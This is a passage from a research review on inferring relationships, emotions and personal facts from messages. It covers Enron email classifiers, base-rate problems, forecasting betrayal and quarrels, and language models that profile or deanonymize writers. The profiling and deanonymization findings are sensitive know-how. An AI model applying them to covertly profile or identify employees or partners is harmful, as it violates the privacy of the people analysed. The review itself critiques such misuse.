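Before using the models on Enron's mail, the team tested them on the labelled Enron sentences. The models for status, support, fun and conflict did as well as they had on Reddit. AUC fell by up to 0.1 for knowledge and power, and similarity and identity did worse. The team couldn't test the romance model because none of the labelled Enron sentences was romantic, and an AUC needs positive examples. The romance model's score of 0.98 therefore applies only to Reddit, and its accuracy on work email is unknown.

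The team then processed 287,098 messages that 9,706 employees had exchanged in 2000 and 2001. They marked an email with a dimension if any sentence in it scored above 0.95, then calculated the share of emails marked with each dimension every week. They expressed this share as a distance from the dimension's average, so that common and rare dimensions would fit on one scale. They left out the dimensions that had transferred badly from Reddit.

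An ordinary sentiment analysis, run for comparison, showed a fairly steady decline that reached its lowest point around the time the company's losses became official. The dimensions changed at different times. When worries about Enron's finances first spread, expressions of status and support fell sharply, meaning that employees thanked, praised and comforted one another less. About three months later, they exchanged much less knowledge. A few weeks before the layoffs, conflict rose sharply and expressions of power collapsed. After the layoffs, the remaining staff offered each other more support for a few weeks.

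The ten dimensions add information because a sentiment score cannot distinguish a week with fewer thank-yous from a week with more quarrels. The explanations for the changes are less secure. Choi and colleagues suggest, for example, that managers gave fewer orders because staff were angry about the coming job cuts. They reached this explanation by matching the curves to what they already knew about the company's collapse, and other explanations could also fit, such as the change in who was writing the emails as employees left. The scale also hides absolute amounts, so if conflict normally varied very little, a rise from 1% to 2% of emails would look very large.

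The published curves describe the whole company, but the software had to score every email to produce them. Someone with those scores could group them by sender and recipient instead of by week and get a list of who seems to be quarrelling with whom.

### What a high AUC is worth in a mailbox

Suppose a company runs a romance classifier on 100,000 internal messages, of which 100 are romantic. Suppose also that it catches 90% of the romantic messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These numbers are invented. The classifier finds 90 of the 100, but it also flags 5% of the remaining 99,900, which is 4,995 messages. Its precision is

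90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

so more than 98 of every 100 flags are wrong.

If the scores of romantic and other messages follow two bell curves of equal width, the invented classifier's 90% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate correspond to an AUC of about 0.98, the same as the best result in the paper. The company could raise the threshold until only one ordinary message in a thousand set off a false alarm. On the same assumptions, the classifier would then catch only about 44 of the 100 romantic messages and wrongly flag about 100 others, so roughly seven in ten flags would still be wrong.

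The confidence scores are also easy to misread, because the models were trained on data in which half the examples were positive. At best, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 when half the sentences are positive. If only one sentence in a thousand is romantic, the same score means odds of 19 to 999, or a probability of about 2%. A manager who saw "romance: 95%" on a screen could not tell that the probability was so low.

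A related classifier shows a similar effect with real data. For *More than Meets the Tie* (2021), Choi, Budak and colleagues collected tweets in which people named a relationship, such as "my dear husband" followed by a username, and used them to label 9.6 million pairs of Twitter users. They then removed the tweets that revealed the relationship and trained a model to sort the pairs into five categories. According to Choi's thesis, the model's average F-measure (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.70 when all categories were equally common and 0.58 on the natural mix. For colleagues and other organisational ties, which made up less than 1% of the labelled pairs, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.50. For couples, who made up about a quarter, it hardly changed. Choi trained the model afresh for each mix, so rarity may not explain the whole difference, but the pattern is what one would expect from it.

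Long emails have an additional problem, because one high-scoring sentence is enough to mark the whole message. Aiello, Joglekar and Quercia (2022), in *Multidimensional Tie Strength and Economic Development*, defend this rule on the grounds that one brief remark can convey trust or affection, and that averaging over a long message would drown it out. That seems right. But every added sentence is another chance for a mistake. If the model wrongly flags 1% of sentences and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in an email of 20 sentences is

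1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

compared with 1% for a one-line reply. In practice the mistakes in one email are probably related, which would lower the figure somewhat. Even so, a person who writes at length will collect more flags of every kind than a person who writes "ok", and a thread that quotes earlier messages may trigger the same false flag again and again.

### Later uses, and the question of misuse

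Aiello and colleagues used the LSTM models to study 630,000 Reddit users whose home state they could estimate. They found that scores varied too much between dimensions for a single threshold to be practical, so they flagged the highest-scoring 1% of messages for each dimension. They considered this a cautious choice that favoured precision. It also means that the number of flags doesn't depend on how common each dimension is. If one message in a thousand were romantic, at least nine out of ten romance flags would be wrong.

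This may not matter much for the researchers' purpose, which was to learn whether patterns of contact go together with wealth. They found that states were richer when their residents exchanged knowledge across many states and got support closer to home. These patterns explained 62% of the variation in economic output per person, compared with 30% for a model based on frequency of contact. Errors can partly cancel out in a statewide average, but an error about two people gives a false account of them.

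In a similar analysis in the 2020 paper, the strongest predictors of a higher suicide rate in a state were more expressions of support and fewer of trust. A pattern across 50 states is very weak evidence of which residents are at risk. Other researchers have used the ten dimensions to study changes of opinion, recovery from opioid use and the migration from Twitter to Mastodon.

Aiello and colleagues also published their data, including scores for individual messages, sender and receiver identifiers, and each user's estimated location. The comments were already public, but a score for conflict or romance between two accounts is new, inferred data, which is subject to its own norms under Nissenbaum's theory.

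Choi and colleagues discuss the limits of their data and models at length, but they do not discuss misuse. They released their code and data, encouraged others to experiment with them, and suggested that the classifiers could contribute to new text-analysis tools for social networking sites. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *U-M researchers train tech tool to find relationship clues from written conversations* (2020), Choi said the tool was for researchers who already have conversation data and want to measure things like changes in support or conflict. But its use is not restricted to researchers. Hugging Face's *10 Social Dimensions* page also offers a copy of the trained models, which an employer or a jealous partner could run on an exported chat.

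Deri and colleagues also proposed ways a social network could use relationship information to help its users. It could show posts from distressed users first to friends who tend to give support, or help users keep sensitive photos from contacts who are not close. Many people would probably welcome both. However, the network would first have to infer the relationships among all its users, and would then have that information available for other purposes.

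The chapter of Choi's thesis on the five-category Twitter model includes an ethics statement. In it, Choi recognises that users may not expect researchers to collect their tweets and that revealing a relationship can be sensitive. Choi therefore reports only aggregate results and promises to share data and models only with people who confirm that they will use them ethically. The 2021 paper on the same model had already announced a publicly available version.

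### How far people disagree about the labels

All the accuracy figures for sentences rest on the assumption that the annotators' labels are right. *P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, May 2026) presents a dataset that makes it possible to examine this assumption. Its 6,000 comments come from YouTube, Reddit and Instagram, and 543 people in the United Kingdom and the United States labelled them with the same ten dimensions. The earlier dataset gave only total votes for each sentence, but this one keeps each person's answers separate, 28,775 in all, and includes their age, gender, politics and personality scores.

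The annotators disagreed a great deal. On Krippendorff's alpha, another measure with the same scale, agreement was highest for conflict, at 0.32 to 0.44 depending on the platform. It was about 0.3 for knowledge, slightly lower for fun, and only 0.12 to 0.18 for romance. Agreement was hardly better than chance for power, at 0.04 to 0.08, and trust, at 0.02 to 0.06.

These figures are in an appendix. In the main text, Cercas Curry and colleagues instead report pairwise kappa, which averages 0.90 for romance and 0.79 for power. They prefer kappa because they expect annotators to differ systematically and do not regard the differences as noise. But the high values probably come mostly from pairs of annotators who both left a rare label unticked. If two annotators each ticked "romance" at random on 5 of 100 comments, they would still agree on about 90 of the 100. Kappa is supposed to correct for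 this, but it seems not to have done so here, since the catch-all label "other" has an average kappa of 0.98 and an alpha of about zero. Alpha is the better guide to whether two readers would spot the same romance.

Low agreement is compatible with the AUC of 0.98 because the 2020 test for romance excluded sentences in which only one annotator saw romance. The model is good at distinguishing sentences that most people find romantic from sentences that nobody does. The comments in P1SCO are also longer than the earlier sentences, which gives readers more to disagree about.

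Some of the disagreement was related to the labellers' gender. In one example, men labelled an Instagram comment as romance and fun, while women labelled it as status, similarity and fun. Across the dataset, men were more likely to see romance where women saw knowledge, trust or support. The differences were modest, and the platform a comment came from had a larger effect than the reader's characteristics. Still, a company that used such labels to look for unwanted advances would get somewhat different results depending on who labelled the data.

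An inference of this kind therefore counts as correct when it matches the majority view of one group of readers. That is a reasonable standard for how a message comes across but a poor one for what the writer feels, and Cercas Curry and colleagues note that their labels give the listener's perspective, not the speaker's. When Martin tells Dana to stop apologising, one annotator might tick power, another support and a third fun, and none of them would know how Martin meant it or how Dana took it.

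Readers can agree much more closely about relationships when they have more context. Rashid and Blanco (2018), in *Characterizing Interactions and Relationships between People*, had two graduate students label relationships in the television comedy *Friends* as, for example, equal or hierarchical, and intimate or not. The students trained on pilot rounds and read each episode from the beginning, and their agreement was between 0.77 and 0.85. Sitcom characters tend to make their relationships obvious, so relationships in real email would be harder to label. The result also suggests that better labels require reading much more of what people have written to each other, which is a worry for privacy.

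Large language models do not remove the difficulty. Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023), in *The Parrot Dilemma*, tested GPT-4 and Llama-2 on ten labelling tasks, including the social dimensions, and found that without training examples the models often did worse than small classifiers trained on human labels. *Social Orientation* (2024) reports that GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators only 20% to 30% of the time on a different set of labels, such as "cold" and "warm-agreeable", while the three humans' agreement with each other was 0.42 on a chance-corrected scale. Those models are now old, and current ones would very likely do better. But if the people who supply the labels cannot agree on what counts as trust, a higher score would mean only a closer match to one group's majority.

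Cercas Curry and colleagues ask that nobody use their dataset to profile people or violate their dignity and autonomy. They released it under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

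## Predicting betrayal, quarrels and break-ups from earlier messages

A classifier for rank or romance labels a relationship that already exists, while a forecasting model estimates, from earlier messages only, whether something such as a betrayal or a break-up will happen later. Researchers can compare a forecast with what happened next, so they rely less on strangers' opinions of what a sentence expresses. But the messages may not contain any sign of the outcome, since the writers may not have decided anything yet.

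The simplest way to test a forecasting model is to give it a fixed part of a conversation, such as the first two comments, and have it predict how the conversation ended. Forecasting during a live conversation is harder. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) describe a live forecast as a probability that the model updates after every new message. The system raises an alarm the first time the probability passes a threshold. The trouble could come in the next message, in twenty messages or never, so an early alarm rests on little evidence and a late one may be useless.

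### Betrayal among allies in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a strategy game in which seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for territory. The game has no dice, and the larger force wins a battle, so players usually need each other's support. They negotiate, mostly in private, and then submit their orders at the same time. A player who has promised support can therefore attack instead.

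Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 online games containing 145,000 messages. Players' orders record who helped or attacked whom, so the team needed no annotators. They defined a friendship as repeated mutual support over at least three seasons (the game's turns), and a betrayal as at least two hostile acts that ended a friendship. The team matched each broken friendship with an unbroken one of similar length at a similar stage of a game. They used only messages from before the last friendly act, when the victim was still cooperating.

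The future betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships, which the researchers tentatively explain as overcompensation. They also used fewer planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims did. Betrayers were more polite than their victims over the friendship as a whole, but became less polite than them just before the attack.

These differences predicted betrayal only weakly. A model that used them correctly identified whether a season belonged to a friendship that would end in betrayal 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always giving the more common answer, a gain of about 70 correct answers across 1,375 seasons. In a second test, the model tried to identify the last season before a betrayal. Such seasons made up 14% of the total. Its F-measure was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, while answering "yes" every time would score about 0.25. Of its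 false alarms, 39% were merely early, coming within two seasons of the last friendly act.

Niculae and colleagues say that the model outperformed the players, who did no better than chance, but this result follows from how they chose the cases. A player who sees a betrayal coming will probably stop helping the other side, and that friendship then never enters the data as a betrayal. The comparison therefore includes only victims who failed to see it coming. The researchers don't expect anyone to predict betrayal with high accuracy, because betrayals would become rare if people could reliably spot them in advance.

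A language model doesn't automatically do better. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) used a small version of Llama 3.1 in a related test, asking it directly whether messages from the game Diplomacy were deceptive. The model flagged nearly half of them. The paper then tried a stricter method, comparing the moves a player proposed with those predicted by Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing program. Few conversations outside a game have a list of legal moves that would allow such a comparison.

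### Wikipedia discussions that turn into attacks

Wikipedia's editors discuss each article on a public talk page, and some discussions start civilly and end in insults. In *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), Zhang, Chang and colleagues tried to predict which discussions would end this way, using only the first comment and the first reply.

Only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, so the team used a classifier to find likely cases and had three people read each one. They kept the 14% that all three judged to end in a personal attack. They paired each of these with a discussion from the same talk page that stayed civil, so that the model could not predict attacks just from topics such as politics and religion. The final dataset had 1,270 conversations.

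Discussions that ended in attacks more often opened with a direct question or a sentence beginning with "you", while those that stayed civil more often opened with a greeting, thanks or a hedge such as "it seems". Given a pair of discussions, a model using such features picked the one that would end in an attack 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding an existing toxicity score raised this to 64.9%. Human volunteers, deciding by majority vote on 100 pairs, got 72%. Predictions based on information about the editors, such as how many edits they had made, were no better than guessing.

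The model's task was easier than a moderator's, because exactly one discussion in every pair was certain to go wrong. A high score for a conversation doesn't identify who is about to do something wrong, because the warning signs can come from the victim. When the future attacker opened the discussion, the person who would later be attacked also tended to reply with "you" and direct questions. In Diplomacy, too, some of the signs of imminent betrayal came from the victims, who made more plans and more requests.

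### How far live forecasting has come

Tran and colleagues compared 13 models on the live version of the task. Their main dataset was 19,578 conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Half ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility. The best model was Gemma 2, a 2024 Google language model that the team trained further for this task.

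In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) then measured how well people do. Nine volunteers read conversations one comment at a time and chose after each one whether to raise an alarm or continue. The table shows their results from the second round, after some practice.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Attacks forecast in time | Civil conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
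| CRAFT, a neural network from 2019 | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 2 with a rule for waiting | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Volunteers, on a sample of 84 conversations | about 70% | 55.6% | 15.6% |

Accuracy has risen by about eight percentage points since 2019, and false alarms have fallen considerably. The best model reached 69.2% on Wikipedia discussions. This is not directly comparable with the 61.6% reported in 2018, when the task was to choose between two discussions rather than follow one as it developed.

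Much of what the models detect seems to be tension that is already there. When Tran and colleagues gave Gemma 2 just the latest comment at each step, its accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 68.7%. In Kim and colleagues' study, 61% of the model's alarms came just before its own estimate of the tension fell, compared with 24% of the volunteers' alarms. The volunteers seemed better at recognising which arguments would calm down. They weren't simply more reluctant to raise alarms, since on average they raised them at lower levels of tension than the model did.

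The rule for waiting imitates this. When Gemma 2 is about to raise an alarm, a language model writes ten possible next replies, and the system delays the alarm if at least eight would bring the estimated risk below the threshold. This removes about a fifth of the false alarms but misses more real attacks. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, had already used generated continuations to forecast the outcome and reported better results than earlier models. Kim and colleagues point out that this test always took place immediately before the final comment, and in live use nobody can know which comment will be the last.

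Researchers have begun to apply the method to conversations about work. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) covers discussions on GitHub, where programmers collaborate on software. A language model first summarises how a discussion has developed, and the forecast is based on that summary.

Gemma 2 is small and old, and a larger model might do better. But the volunteers, who presumably understood the conversations, were right only about 70% of the time. An argument can still go either way halfway through, and no model can detect an outcome the participants haven't settled. Where attacks are rarer than in these evenly split datasets, most alarms would be false for the same reason as with the romance classifier.

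### Small words before a break-up

The best-known study of break-ups relies on function words, such as "I", "we", "the" and "of", which hold sentences together and which people choose with little thought. *Evidence of an impending breakup may exist in everyday conversation* (Seraj, Pennebaker and Blackburn, 2021) follows 6,803 people who had posted about a break-up on the Reddit forum r/BreakUps. It covers more than a million of their posts across Reddit, for up to a year before and a year after.

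Psychologists usually count such words with a program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which has a list of words for each category and calculates what percentage of a text's words are on each list. The invented message "I think we can move the dinner to Friday if you want" has twelve words, including one "I" and one "we", so it scores 1/12, or 8.3%, for both I-words and we-words. The scores don't depend on what the message is about, or on whether "we" means a couple, a family or a football team.

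Another score, from 0 to 100, is meant to measure analytic thinking. *The psychological impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on business leadership*, which applies LIWC to chief executives' calls with investors, explains that the score rises with articles and prepositions because people tend to use these when they refer to things and how they are connected. It falls with pronouns, auxiliary verbs, adverbs, conjunctions and negations, which are more typical of storytelling. "The booking for the restaurant on Friday needs a change of time" also has twelve words and is about much the same dinner, but it would score higher because it has three articles, three prepositions and no pronouns, which does not necessarily mean that its writer was thinking more analytically.

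*Use of Pronouns May Show Signs of an Impending Breakup* (UT Austin News, 2021) reports that the Reddit users' language began to change, on average, about three months before the break-up. They used "I" and "we" more, scored lower on analytic thinking and used more words associated with working something out. The changes peaked on the day of the break-up and lasted about six months. They appeared whether users had left their partner or been left, and even in posts about sport or cooking. Seraj interprets them as signs of a heavy mental load and of growing self-focus, which other studies have linked to depression.

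The university and the researchers also say that the signs appear before either partner realises where the relationship is heading. Word counts can't show this, because someone who is planning to leave may have known for months without saying so on Reddit.

More importantly, the study doesn't measure how well anyone could forecast a break-up. In *How Long Does It Take to Get Over Someone?*, written for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Seraj and Blackburn explain that they analysed all their data in aggregate to protect users' anonymity. They also chose people whose relationships had already ended. To interpret a rise in one person's use of "I", we would need to know how often it happens to people who stay together. The researchers found similar patterns in people going through divorce and weaker ones in other upheavals, so the same rise might reflect a bereavement.

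An earlier study, *From "I love you babe" to "leave me alone"* (2014), did include couples who stayed together. It followed couples on Twitter in which at least one partner's profile mentioned the other. As a break-up approached, people sent a smaller share of their messages to their partner and a larger share to others. Couples in which one partner had largely stopped responding were also more likely to separate. An observer could measure these patterns from metadata alone.

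Couples' communication may not give much advance warning of trouble. *Within-Couple Associations Between Communication and Relationship Satisfaction Over Time* combines three studies that followed couples for long periods. Couples were more satisfied than usual when they communicated less negatively than usual, but the studies found inconsistent evidence that a change in communication predicted a later change in satisfaction. The studies used observation and questionnaires, months apart, so they could have missed faster changes. Still, they suggest that a couple's messages may reveal the current state of the relationship better than its state months later.

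### Couples who agreed to take part

Researchers can study private messages with consent, but the work is slow. In *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication*, Steinebach, Stein and Schnell (2025) asked couples to chat in a special app, which both partners had to install, and to rate their own and their partner's feelings while chatting. Of the 121 couples who began, only 51 supplied enough ratings, even after the researchers lowered the minimum and added a €20 voucher. Partners could follow each other's moods to some extent, but they also tended to assume the other felt as they did.

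This was a test of people's judgement, not of a model's forecasts. It does include each person's own account of how they felt at the time, which the Reddit and Twitter studies lack. *ChatDashboard* describes another approach, in which people donate their WhatsApp logs to researchers. Donors can at least see what the file contains, but the researchers also need the agreement of the other person in each chat. There is still no good figure for how accurately a language model can forecast a break-up from a couple's private messages.

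### Using a forecast on one person

An average over thousands of people can reveal a change far too small to see in one of them. Suppose, using invented percentages, that I-words normally make up 5% of what people write and rise to 5.5% before a break-up. With 6,803 people, the rise would be easy to detect. But if one person's weekly figure ordinarily moves between 3% and 8%, depending on whether they are writing about a recipe or a bad day, you could infer almost nothing about their marriage from a week at 5.5%.

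Betrayal is also easier to identify in Diplomacy than in an office or a marriage, because the game's orders show who betrayed whom and when. At work, people might never agree on whether a colleague who applied for the same promotion was disloyal. The researchers also had the players' messages for the whole of each friendship, whereas couples who live together say most things aloud.

The most serious difference from labelling is that someone can act on a forecast before anything has happened. Suppose software predicts a quarrel between Dana and Martin, and Karen moves Dana to another team. If no quarrel follows, the company can't tell whether it prevented one or whether none was going to happen, though it may count the transfer as a success. Dana can't prove that she would have stayed on good terms with Martin, and the transfer may damage her standing. If the company intervenes after every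 alarm, it also loses the evidence it would need to find out whether its alarms are usually wrong.

There is a reasonable case for acting early, because if an employer or moderator waits for the abuse, someone has to suffer it first. Zhang and colleagues wanted to give warnings while a conversation "might still be salvaged". Gemma 2 raises its correct alarms an average of about four comments before the attack, which leaves time to reconsider a reply. These forecasts suit a small intervention that does little harm if the alarm is false, but they are a poor basis for a transfer, a disciplinary meeting or a note in someone's file.

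Most of the uses the researchers propose are of this smaller kind. ConvoWizard, a tool for online discussions, shows users how likely the conversation is to go wrong and whether their draft reply would make matters worse. *SpeakSoftly* (2026) presents a language-model tool that prompts couples to use less hostile wording during an argument. In *ConflictLens* (Chun, Zhang and Xia, 2025), people annotate a conflict with their partner and then practise handling it with a simulated partner. Seraj and colleagues imagine a journal app that would detect extreme distress in its user's language and suggest professional help.

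These designs show the forecast to someone in the conversation, who knows the context and can ignore it. They will sometimes need to, since 62% of ConvoWizard's users reported that false alarms were a common problem. Forecasts for moderators offer less of this protection, and Tran and colleagues advise that people should supervise such systems and that users should know about them in advance.

Kim and colleagues warn that even a well-meant intervention can disrupt legitimate disagreement or suppress minority views. The risk is greater when the alert goes to a manager. Direct questions and sentences that begin with "you" are warning signs of a quarrel on Wikipedia, but an employee may also use them to ask a superior about inconsistent figures.

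## Large language models that infer personal facts from ordinary text

Choi and colleagues needed thousands of labelled sentences to train their ten classifiers, which can be used for only ten questions. Anyone with access to a large language model can skip this preparation, paste in an email thread and ask in plain words whether Martin outranks Dana, whether the two get on, or whether either seems unwell.

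The model also reads the messages together, whereas Choi's classifiers scored each sentence on its own. How much the extra context helps varies by dataset. According to *VowelPrompt* (2026), giving GPT-4o the conversation as well as the line to be classified raised its accuracy at identifying emotions from 43% to 56% on one set of acted dialogues, but only from 61% to 63% on dialogue from *Friends*.

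A language model can also explain its answer. A classifier might score Dana's email 0.80 for deference, but a language model can write that she apologises for chasing Martin and asks whether he could "possibly" help.

A language model can infer personal facts as accurately as a program trained for the task, even without task-specific training data. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked GPT-4 to guess the gender of 1,900 Twitter users from their tweets, and it guessed correctly for 90.2% of them. The best program in a 2018 competition had been trained for this task on 3,000 users and reached 82.2% on different users from the same collection.

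### Eight facts about 520 Reddit users

In their main experiment, Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, from forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. Two of the researchers read the comments and worked out what they could about each person's age, sex, education, occupation, income, location, place of birth and relationship status. They could see which forum a comment came from and use a search engine for difficult cases. The researchers gave GPT-4 and eight other models only the comments and their dates. Their prompt framed the task as a guessing game, with instructions to reason step by step and make three guesses at each fact.

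In one example, which the researchers invented to resemble the real comments, someone complains about a nasty intersection on their commute: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn." In a hook turn, a driver who wants to turn right waits on the left side of the junction until the lights change. GPT-4 gave the writer's location as Melbourne because the term is used particularly there. The word "commute" also suggests that the writer lives there rather than visiting. The writer was only complaining about traffic, and many readers outside Australia would not have been able to tell where the writer lives.

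GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. An age within five years counted as correct.

| Fact | First guess correct | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 279 |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 41 |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 165 |
| Location | 86.2% | 232 |
| Age | 78.3% | 120 |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 74 |
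| Education | 67.8% | 115 |
| Income | 62.5% | 40 |

The two researchers spent about 112 hours on the profiles, which would cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20.

The 85.5% applies only to facts that human readers could find. The researchers looked for eight facts about each of 520 people, or 4,160 in total, and were reasonably sure of 1,066, about a quarter. The study doesn't show how often GPT-4 would be right about the rest, for which people had left fewer clues, though GPT-4 would probably still guess if asked. The researchers also didn't check their answers with the Reddit users. When two researchers labelled the same profiles, they agreed on 222 of 246 facts, so some of GPT-4's apparent mistakes may have been the researchers' own.

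The high score for relationship status should be read with particular caution, because the model had only four options (no relationship, in a relationship, married or divorced) and the researchers had rated about nine in ten of these cases as easy. Presumably many of the users had mentioned a husband or a girlfriend. It is much easier to tell from such a remark that someone is married than to tell whether the marriage is happy.

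### Newer results on facts and identities

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used a better source of correct answers, the age and sex that 208 Reddit users had displayed beside their usernames. They removed comments that directly revealed the answer, leaving an average of 450 per person. When they gave GPT-4o a person's whole history, as Staab and colleagues had done, it was right 92.1% of the time. Age and sex are fairly easy to infer, however. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) tested the newer GPT-5.2 on people's chatbot conversations, and the model's output on family composition scored highly in only about 45% of cases.

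The newest models can sometimes name the writer. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. It also identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews that had never been public, from a 2020 machine-learning conference.

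Models can name the writer of a text because they have probably seen other writing by the same person in training. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, named fewer than 2% of the writers it had said it did not know at all. Someone who writes only private emails is therefore at little risk of being named this way. But removing the names from a company's mail may no longer hide the identity of an employee who posts a lot online.

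### Who two people are to each other

Models do much worse at working out how two people are related. In *Who Are They to Each Other?*, Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of 607 unscripted conversations and asked whether the speakers already knew each other. GPT-5 mini was right 67.7% of the time. Answering yes every time would have scored 72.7%, the share of pairs who did know each other, but would have identified no strangers.

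GPT-5 mini named the right kind of relationship for 42.6% of the pairs who knew each other. It recognised 13 of the 51 romantic couples and only 2 of the 102 pairs of relatives. The larger GPT-5.4 did worse with more reasoning. It was right 41.4% of the time on its default setting and 25.5% on its highest reasoning setting. The researchers suggest that the task depends less on long chains of deduction than on combining small clues from across a conversation.

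Volunteers who read 50 of the transcripts correctly identified the kind of relationship 29.6% of the time, compared with 48.7% for GPT-5 mini on the same conversations.

In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by removing most of the clues that the topic of conversation could give. Friends and strangers all discussed the same type of ice-breaker question in 20-second clips. None of 26 models did reliably better than chance from the text alone, and neither did people. The most accurate model recognised 92% of the strangers but only 21% of the pairs who knew each other, because it usually answered "strangers". With sound, the best model reached 66.7% accuracy.

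Both studies used speech, but written messages often contain more evidence, such as job titles, signatures and references to a shared past. Girard and colleagues also cite research in which GPT-4o inferred relationships from film dialogue well above chance. A model will probably infer the relationship correctly from a thread that mentions the children and the mortgage. These results give little reason to trust a model when tone is the only evidence, as in much of Dana and Martin's correspondence.

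### Emotions that people don't state

Emotions are also harder to identify when people hide them. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on apparent and hidden emotions. In English, GPT-5 identified 60% of the apparent emotions but only 32% of the hidden ones, and no model exceeded 38% on the hidden ones. GPT-5 did better in Chinese, identifying 67% of the apparent emotions and 58% of the hidden ones.

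In one of their test cases, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature" without saying what is wrong with it, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labeled the colleague as aggrieved, but the answer key listed aversion or dissatisfaction. The models repeatedly made this error, labeling restrained resistance as hurt. A manager who relied on such a label might comfort an employee who was objecting to the manager's behavior.

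In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) found that four openly available models were poor at recognising fear and disgust. They then had four people relabel samples of the same dialogues. With the original label counted as a fifth opinion, at least four of the five agreed in only 35% of cases, and most of those were lines labelled neutral. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable readings of lines that have no single right answer.

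A writer's own account is a better standard for what they felt. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) compared models' answers with emotions that people had disclosed, and no model matched more than 40% of them without examples to learn from. *SocialNLI* (2025) found that models were worse than humans at reasoning about dialogue full of sarcasm and irony. Most of the models in these studies are at least a year old, and current ones may well do better. But a short message often doesn't contain enough evidence for even a better model to tell what its writer felt.

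### Whether a person could infer the same by reading

One defence of this software is that a careful reader could draw the same conclusions. The Reddit study partly supports this, because Staab and colleagues marked GPT-4 against conclusions that human readers had drawn.

The difference in cost still matters. In that study, a profile cost about four cents from GPT-4 and more than four dollars from a person. Profiling 10,000 employees with a similar amount of text from each would cost about $400 instead of $43,000. OpenAI soon cut the price of newer versions of GPT-4 to about a third. An employer could therefore have everyone's messages read out of curiosity, without the strong reason it would need to spend $43,000.

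Some inferences are also beyond almost any human reader, such as recognising thousands of Reddit users from single comments. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models linked pseudonymous accounts in many cases where earlier methods could not have worked because the data lacked the structure they needed.

People can't easily protect themselves by being careful about what they write, because it is hard to tell what a model could infer from a text and even harder to rewrite the text to prevent the inference. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did little better than chance.

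The defence is most convincing when the reader is the intended recipient. Dana expects Martin to form an impression of her from her email, and he knows her well enough to correct it later. She does not expect a stranger to form one by running the whole company's mail through a model.

### Convincing reasons for wrong guesses

A guess is easier to mistake for a finding when it is presented in a well-written paragraph than when it is presented as a score of 0.80. If someone asked a model whether Martin was annoyed with Dana, it could cite his remark that she did this in March too as a sign of impatience or, just as easily, as friendly teasing. Either explanation would sound sensible to a manager who had never met them.

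The reason a model gives may also have little to do with its answer. When Desai and colleagues asked models whether a human or an AI had written a text, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a date in the text was too early for AI. The researchers then changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that contained dates. At most four verdicts changed, no more than when they asked the same question again, so the dates evidently had not decided most of the answers.

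Explanations can give people a way to check a system's conclusions. Khan and colleagues designed their system for this purpose, linking each conclusion to particular posts, typically about 3% of a person's history. Two people who didn't know which posts the system had cited judged that the cited posts supported its conclusion 85% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen posts by the same person. But the citations left out much of the evidence. When GPT-4o saw only the cited posts, it got the person's age or sex right 51.9% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the full system.

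A model's numerical confidence can be more useful than its explanation if someone has tested it. When Claude Fable 5.2 named a writer with at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. Desai and colleagues could calculate this because they knew who had written each text. An employer who asks a model whether two employees dislike each other usually has no such record, so the employer can't check how often answers given with 90% confidence are correct.

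### What people thought of inferences about themselves

People can check inferences about themselves much more easily, as ChatGPT users did in a May 2026 study by Monteiro and colleagues. Its tool listed facts each participant had stated and drew further conclusions from them, with links to the original messages. Participants chose half of the conclusions they rated, and the tool chose the rest, picking the most sensitive in each category.

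People were much less comfortable with intrusive conclusions when they were also surprising, giving them an average comfort rating of 1.74 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for intrusive but unsurprising ones. One participant responded to the suggestion that she might be socially isolated by saying, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the suggestion, but she hadn't expected the system to work it out from her earlier chats.

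Participants saw no use in the system knowing 23 of the 166 things it had correctly inferred. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about family. Others objected when the system treated a single request as a lasting habit, or attributed to them something another person had typed into a shared account.

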